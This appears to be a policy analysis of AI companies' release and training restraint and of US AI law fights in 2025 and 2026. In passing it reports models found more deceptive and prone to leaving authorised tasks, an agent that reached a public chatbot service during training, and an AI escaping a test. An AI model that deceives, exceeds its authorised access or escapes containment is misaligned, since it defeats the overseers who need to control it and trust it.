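The clearest case of restraint is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched what its developers and users intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Few of the arrangements of 2023 and 2024 had clearly led a company to give up an imminent product because of what its own staff had found.

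OpenAI wrote in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That is plausible, but the delay was short. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month, so customers waited at most two months longer for a new model than OpenAI had planned. OpenAI may have used some of that time to fix the faults, in which case the delay served its purpose. But such a short delay is weak evidence of whether the company would accept one of six months or a year.

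Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* pointed out, so by early December the pause had lasted a few weeks at most.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages because of government pressure rather than its own safety policy. In June, the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release and approved access customer by customer because of security concerns, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

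Release dates are easy to check, but they show only when the public gets a model. A company can delay a release while its staff use the model to build the next one.

### Use inside the companies

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to the article, both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

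Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. The article relies on insiders, who may not be typical, and does not quantify the gap between internal and public models. If the article is right, however, companies can be cautious about releases and still make fast progress.

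Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. It is also testing a shorter version of Amodei's speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff may use it for safety and security work but not for research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland estimates that if this wait applied throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of most white-collar work by about four weeks.

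This is more than a gesture, but Anthropic introduced it as an experiment and can end it at any time. The wait is also less than a quarter of the minimum Amodei recommends the law require. No outsider has yet published a check on whether staff comply, though METR's embedded team would be well placed to do one.

### Training

OpenAI delayed training more than once, starting with the pauses it announced in August. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. In September, the company paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes the company as saying that this had a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI has not published a figure. TechCrunch linked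 the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It would last at least six weeks, and he said the company would extend it if its safety work was not good enough by then. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

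Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is this low because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, so it may start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Amodei acknowledges that this research will offset some of the delay. The transfer of staff to safety work may matter more, since they are no longer improving capabilities.

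Outsiders also cannot tell how fast Anthropic would otherwise have gone. A training run can slip because chips arrive late or the code is not ready, and a company gets more credit if it says the delay was for safety. The staff transfers make Anthropic's explanation more believable, but only records of its earlier plans could confirm it.

### The industry's overall pace

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. METR was an outsider with access to internal data, so its estimate is better evidence than a company's statement, but other researchers cannot check it because of Anthropic's heavy redactions. The estimate also covers only one company and is less informative about work where success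 is hard to define. METR made it before the delay to pretraining, so it cannot show whether that delay worked.

Suppose a company advances at twice its earlier speed but stops completely for six weeks of the year. In the other 46 weeks, it makes as much progress as it used to make in 92, or about 1.8 years. To return to its earlier average speed, it would have to stop for half the year or work at half its new speed throughout.

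The second measurement comes from OpenAI, which on 22 November published a record of how well its base models, which have finished only pretraining, predicted the company's internal code. The record uses pretraining loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a fall in perplexity from 4 to 2 means a fall in loss from about 1.39 to 0.69. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computation and data used in training, would have suggested a slower decline.

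Because the record goes back to 2022, it gives a baseline from before the recent calls for restraint. But outsiders cannot verify it, because the test text is private. Loss falling seven times faster does not mean that models became useful seven times faster. A long average can also hide a recent change. If loss had fallen 8.75 times faster than before for eight months and then not at all for two, the ten-month average would still be seven times the earlier rate. The figure is strong evidence that progress was fast over 2026 as a whole, but it does not rule out that OpenAI slowed down in the autumn.

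New models and research results are even less useful for judging the last few weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra, the new Claude models and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude all appeared in November, but companies may have done most of the training months earlier. A delay to pretraining in November would not affect products until 2027.

Restraint by two companies may also not slow the industry much. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google signed the White House accord and Hassabis supported pacing, but neither commits the company to delay a model. If Google catches up while Anthropic waits, Anthropic will have to decide in January whether its safety work is good enough, just as waiting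 becomes more damaging to its competitive position.

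## Political pressure on United States rules, 2025–2026

A law that slowed every frontier company at once would let Anthropic wait without worrying that Google might catch up. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law, and some of its members had tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. The Trump administration had promised to leave the industry alone, but in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold one back.

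### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Federal preemption stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a form of it to the budget bill that carried Trump's tax cuts. The Senate commerce committee published its version in June. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, a state that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

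Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, tried to save the ban by agreeing with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to cut it to five years. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that this would do nothing for children or consumers. She thought it might affect laws on civil rights and children's online safety, among others, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

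Blackburn then gave up on the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether. She cited her years of work with state legislators and parents, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. After the compromise collapsed, supporters had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, the Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day by 51 votes to 50, so Republican leaders could not risk losing a vote over a side issue. Still, two of the world's largest companies and the White House had wanted the ban and failed to get it. Nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force, by Reason's count, and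 legislators had proposed nearly 1,000 more.

### Later attempts at preemption

On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order also restricted broadband money for states that did not comply with a proposed national framework, much as the Senate committee's text had done. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with a federal one.

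The next proposal in Congress was bipartisan. On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the clause preempting state laws had already brought Trahan significant criticism. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

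| Attempt | State laws affected | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate budget bill, June 2025 | AI laws in states that took the new broadband money | Ten years | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | A weaker version of the same ban | Five years | Blackburn withdrew her support |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Any that the task force challenges, or that cost a state its funding | No end date | States continued to pass AI laws |
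| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development | Three years | Sponsors moved the frontier rules to a new bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents | No end date | Sent to committee |

Over time, the proposals in Congress covered fewer subjects and included more federal rules in return. The 2025 ban would not have replaced state rules with federal ones, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets federal duties on every subject it takes away from the states. But the act has no end date, so a state could not regulate those subjects again after three years if the federal rules proved too weak.

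### One national rule or many state ones

A company cannot easily build one version of a frontier model for New York and another for Texas, so if one large state sets a strict rule, people in other states live with the results without having voted for it. The federal government also has secret intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that no state can match. Obernolte and Trahan's main argument for a single standard is that a "patchwork" of state laws would be expensive to follow.

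The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on whether the laws conflict. California generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The two laws are nearly identical in most other respects. A patchwork becomes a much bigger problem when one state requires what another forbids, but nobody has shown that frontier safety laws conflict in this way.

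Supporters of state laws point out that Congress has rarely acted. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentions state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. States can also try out rules that Congress later copies. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring frontier companies to hire outside auditors, which they might never have tried if the 2025 ban had passed. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the Obernolte–Trahan draft, published soon afterwards, took up the same idea and greatly expanded it.

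Both sides could accept a federal law at least as strict as the state laws it replaced. They disagree mostly about what happens if Congress removes the state laws before passing a federal law, or replaces them with something weaker.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after signing

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it.

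In New York, a governor can renegotiate a bill that the legislature has already passed. Legislators usually wait for the governor to ask for a bill, which can take until the end of the year. The governor may then demand "chapter amendments", changes that legislators promise to pass after the signing, and may veto the bill if they refuse. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements in employment contracts. The legislature passed it in June 2023, and the governor requested and vetoed it three days before Christmas.

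Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations on RAISE by proposing to replace it with text almost identical to SB 53. City & State (2025) reported that she treated this as her best offer and that legislators at first could not accept it. They eventually won some changes, and she signed the bill on 19 December. The state senate approved the promised amendments 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and Hochul signed them in March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

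The table relies mainly on Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Developers that spend more than $100 million on computation | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
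| **Safety plan** | Publish one before release | Publish a more detailed one, but not necessarily before release |
| **Report on each new model** | None | Publish one before release |
| **Incidents** | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |
| **Largest fine** | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
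| **Enforcement** | Attorney general sues | Attorney general sues, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services collects reports and can write further rules |
| **Registration** | None | Large developers file a statement of ownership and pay for the office |

The most important change was the removal of the ban on dangerous releases. Under the June text, a court could have decided that a model was too risky to sell. Under the final law, as in California, a company can release almost anything if it publishes the required documents and follows its own plan. The large cut in fines matters less, because even the original $10 million fine would hardly have deterred a company that earns $20 billion a year, which takes in that amount in under four and a half hours.

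The new office is stronger than anything in the June bill or SB 53. It can add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, and developers' fees give it its own budget. The negotiation weakened the limits on companies but gave the state more power to find out what they were doing.

### Who asked for the changes

City & State attributes the earlier weakening of SB 53 to wealthy and powerful AI developers. Hochul started from SB 53, which brought many of the developers' gains to New York, whether or not anyone lobbied her for each one. Doing so removed the release ban and the high fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that she preferred a flat fine of $1 million. Legislators got her to accept $3 million for repeat violations and to keep the 72-hour deadline.

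The industry also put pressure on Bores. In November 2025, before Hochul had signed the bill, Leading the Future announced that it would oppose his bid for Congress. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman are among the campaign group's funders. Other legislators could see that they might face similar opposition if they sponsored a bill like it.

Some changes have other explanations. The bill originally required outside audits, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, an amendment removed that requirement before Hochul's negotiation. New York may have changed the definition of who is covered to match California's law, which is what critics of a patchwork of state laws say they want. New York also limited the law to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempted universities doing research.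 The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the in-state limit could help the law survive a challenge under the Constitution's commerce clause, which restricts how far a state can regulate business elsewhere.

Hochul signed the bill eight days after Trump's order against state laws. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the order made her more cautious.

### Audits return in Illinois and California

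Neither the California nor the New York law kept its audit requirement, but Illinois's Senate Bill 315, by Representative Daniel Didech, included one in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors.

Newsom signed two more California bills by early September. Senate Bill 813 has a state agency choose "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models. Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from offering the audits the bill covers. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their models, but neither new bill does.

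The Hugging Face attack in July probably helped the California bills, but the Illinois legislature had already acted by early June. A simpler explanation for both states is that legislators built on earlier laws. A state that already requires companies to publish a safety plan can add a check on that plan without having to argue for the whole law again.

In September, Didech, Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also asked frontier companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves and have outsiders verify it. All three had already written binding rules. They said they did not see the agreement as a replacement for laws, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

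### The June order on early access

The Trump administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic at first gave it to only about 50 organisations. Officials then argued for months about whether the government should check such models before release.

In late May, the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an order on the subject, then abruptly called off the signing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the order he signed on 2 June as nearly identical to the shelved draft. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

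1. A developer submits a model to the government for evaluation.
2. Agencies test its hacking ability with secret benchmarks, and the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying agency, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

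The drafts differed most visibly in how long they gave the government access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days. The final figure is much closer to their number, which suggests that they had some influence. But Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes it as a compromise between officials who worried about national security and others who opposed regulation, so the companies may have asked for something that part of the White House already wanted.

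On the day of the signing, OpenAI called for more oversight, including compulsory government tests of the most powerful models, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had both safety and business in mind, since rich companies can afford such tests more easily and cheap Chinese models might have to leave the American market. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, partly because it thought such matters belonged to the federal government, and its new position is at least consistent with that argument.

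The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced a company to take its models off the market.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5, a public Anthropic model, to perform hacking tasks that its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Amazon's chief executive told the government. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a more restricted model. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

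Anthropic and the government disagree about whether this action was necessary. Anthropic said other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us". The government did not publicly identify a specific threat, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right.

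Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 1 July, Anthropic restored everyone's access to Fable 5. In return, Lutnick wrote, the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Commerce Department usually explains such decisions in an official journal, but it negotiated this one privately.

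The order rested on an uncertain reading of the law. Export controls restrict sending goods and technical information abroad, and they can also cover showing sensitive technology to a foreigner inside the United States. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the difficulty of applying these controls when the model and its weights stay in the country and foreigners only send it questions and receive answers. An essay for the Harvard Law Review adds that model weights never got their own category on the control list. A Biden administration rule would have created one, but Trump's Commerce Department cancelled it in May 2025. Anthropic's models became available again before any court ruled on the matter.

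### Why critics call it licensing

A licence is permission that a business must have before it sells something. No law requires one for AI models. Adam Conner argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that companies now need one in practice. His argument has three parts:

- The June order lets the government decide which models need special treatment and help choose who gets them early.
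- The action against Anthropic showed every other company what could happen if it did not cooperate.
- Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group because the government asked it to, and waited until July for approval to release it widely.

The Center for American Progress is left-leaning and opposes much of what Trump does, but some people on the right reached the same conclusion. An article in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the June order an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this is the worst kind of licensing because companies learn the rules only after breaking them. The writer suspects that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The two were already fighting over military uses of AI before the order, and the Pentagon had labelled the company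 a risk to its supply chain in March.

The argument is convincing about June 2026, but it is less clear whether it describes a lasting system. It rests on two companies' models, and Just Security points out that a permit requirement with no basis in law would probably fail in court. But OpenAI did not go to court. A frontier company that depends on the government for contracts, chip exports and goodwill may prefer to wait two weeks. If so, the practice can continue without a legal test.

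The government stopped a frontier model within hours, which neither SB 53 nor any voluntary commitment had made possible. But it did so without published criteria, an independent finding or an appeal, so a future president could use the same method to decide which models to stop based on whether he liked the company, not on whether the model was dangerous.

### A framework the public has not seen

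The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported two days later that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. That month, officials shared its main points with a handful of technology companies. In September, more than two dozen groups and campaigners from the left and right asked for its release. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to get it under freedom of information law. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

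In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some remaining unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute, which has often tested American models before release.

Keeping part of such a framework secret makes sense, because a company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a list of the government's worries might help a hacker. Consulting companies also makes sense, because they know which tests are practical. The government can do both and still publish the basic rules. The Atlantic Council's article proposes publishing the criteria for restricting a model and keeping only technical details secret.

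The European code, by contrast, was published in three drafts, so outsiders could see the rule on independent evaluators get weaker and object. If a company persuaded American officials to drop a test in August 2026, nobody else would know the test had existed. The June order also gave most of the technical work to intelligence and cyber agencies. It left CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, in a supporting role, even though CAISI already had agreements to test models from five frontier companies.

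### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would replace secret arrangements with public ones. They introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two other Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. It would apply to models over 10²⁶ operations and place extra duties on two groups of developers, whose revenue and spending it would measure over three years.

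| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| **Spending on AI development** | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| **Outside check** | A yearly audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework | The same audit, plus continuous assessment of whether the framework is good enough |
| **Who does it** | A competent outsider with no financial interest in the company | For the assessment, an organisation with a government licence |

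Unlike SB 53's main duties, the spending test would cover a start-up that has spent billions before earning much. The second kind of check would address thin frameworks, such as the one Anthropic wrote for SB 53, because a licensed assessor would have to judge the framework itself as well as whether the company followed it.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the minimum standards for frameworks and assessments. The department would have to publish drafts for public comment, as federal agencies normally do. Each assessor would propose its own methods and could lose its licence if those methods became outdated.

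The bill has weaknesses. Companies would still choose and pay their assessors, as Gujarat's factories once did. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. The standard for acceptable risk is lenient, since a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $40 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Yet most of the benefit might go to the company and its customers, while other people might bear most of the damage.

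In other ways, the bill is stricter than state law. Companies would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, whether or not it hurt anyone, so an escape like the one in July would clearly count. The maximum fine is $1 million, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that ignored the law for a month could owe $30 million.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the secretary would have to publish it with reasons. Congress would hear of any order within three days. A company could ask for a hearing but usually could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order. Anyone who deliberately violated an order could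 go to prison for up to ten years.

No official, including the president, could restrict a model for this kind of risk in any other way. The government could not issue another order like the one against Anthropic unless it gave a different reason, such as ordinary espionage. The sponsors strengthened the government's power and limited how it could be used.

The preemption clause does not apply to general laws, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI over unfair competition and public nuisance. The main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law look much more vulnerable to preemption, but the clause covers laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and states might argue that an existing law's duties are not new. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act.

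According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the June draft protected whistleblowers. The July bill does not, although the sponsors had split it from a larger package and could put the protection in another part. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Peters says that comments from researchers, experts and campaigners improved the bill, and Houchin mentions that week's news of an AI system breaking out of a test. The incident gave the sponsors a good argument but came too late to have shaped much of the text, which is dated 22 July.

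### Other bills and inquiries

Congress considered several other proposals after the summer's incidents. *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the first two proposals in the table, and LaCasse describes the others.

| Proposal | Main rule | Outside audits | Who would set the standards | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to slow or shut down advanced models | Not part of the published summary | Not specified there | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
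| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report dangerous abilities, breaches and incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days | Not part of the published summary | Not specified there | Moran |
| Senate safety bill, under negotiation in September | "Commonsense guardrails", in Amy Klobuchar's words | Undecided in public | Undecided in public | Klobuchar (Democrat), Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans) |
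| Bernie Sanders's planned bill | Ban superintelligent AI and pause AI development | A ban would need inspection, but he had not published a text | Congress would set the ban itself | Sanders (independent) |

Cruz's part in the Senate talks was a notable change from a year earlier, when he led the effort to ban state AI laws. People close to the talks told Semafor that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation was a major reason for the bill. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. OpenAI meanwhile urged congressional offices to pass safety legislation quickly and said it would also support some state laws.

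In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Sam Altman that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and gave him until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". Sanders arranged a closed briefing for senators from both parties, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. In the House, some Democrats prepared to set up a committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. That power could matter more than another letter, because a company can answer a letter with material it has already published.

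### Campaign money, the midterms and opinion polls

Frontier AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the argument over AI rules in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which favoured candidates who wanted light national rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funds, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

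The better-funded side does not seem to have won. Democrats took both houses of Congress by wide margins, and the newsletter Transformer judged after the election that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. These results are weak evidence that supporting AI safety wins votes, because campaign groups often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, and Democrats did well for many reasons unrelated to AI.

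Analysts also differ on how much AI mattered. The law firm WilmerHale called it a newly prominent issue, with candidates from both parties talking about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer thought that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, since candidates may talk about a subject that few voters put first. The candidates' subjects were also not closely related to audits and rogue agents, so voters' anger about a data centre's effect on electricity bills does not necessarily mean they support the FRONTIER Act.

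Polls show broad unease. In an AP-NORC survey published in October, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. In September, 73 percent told Quinnipiac that they were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though those who were "somewhat" concerned may still think the danger is remote. Neither question covered what people would give up for a slower pace, or whether Congress or their state should make the rules.

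The result improves the prospects for legislation. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, and Transformer thinks strong laws have become much more likely. But the FRONTIER Act and the other bills expire with the old Congress in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Any new bill will also need the signature of Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
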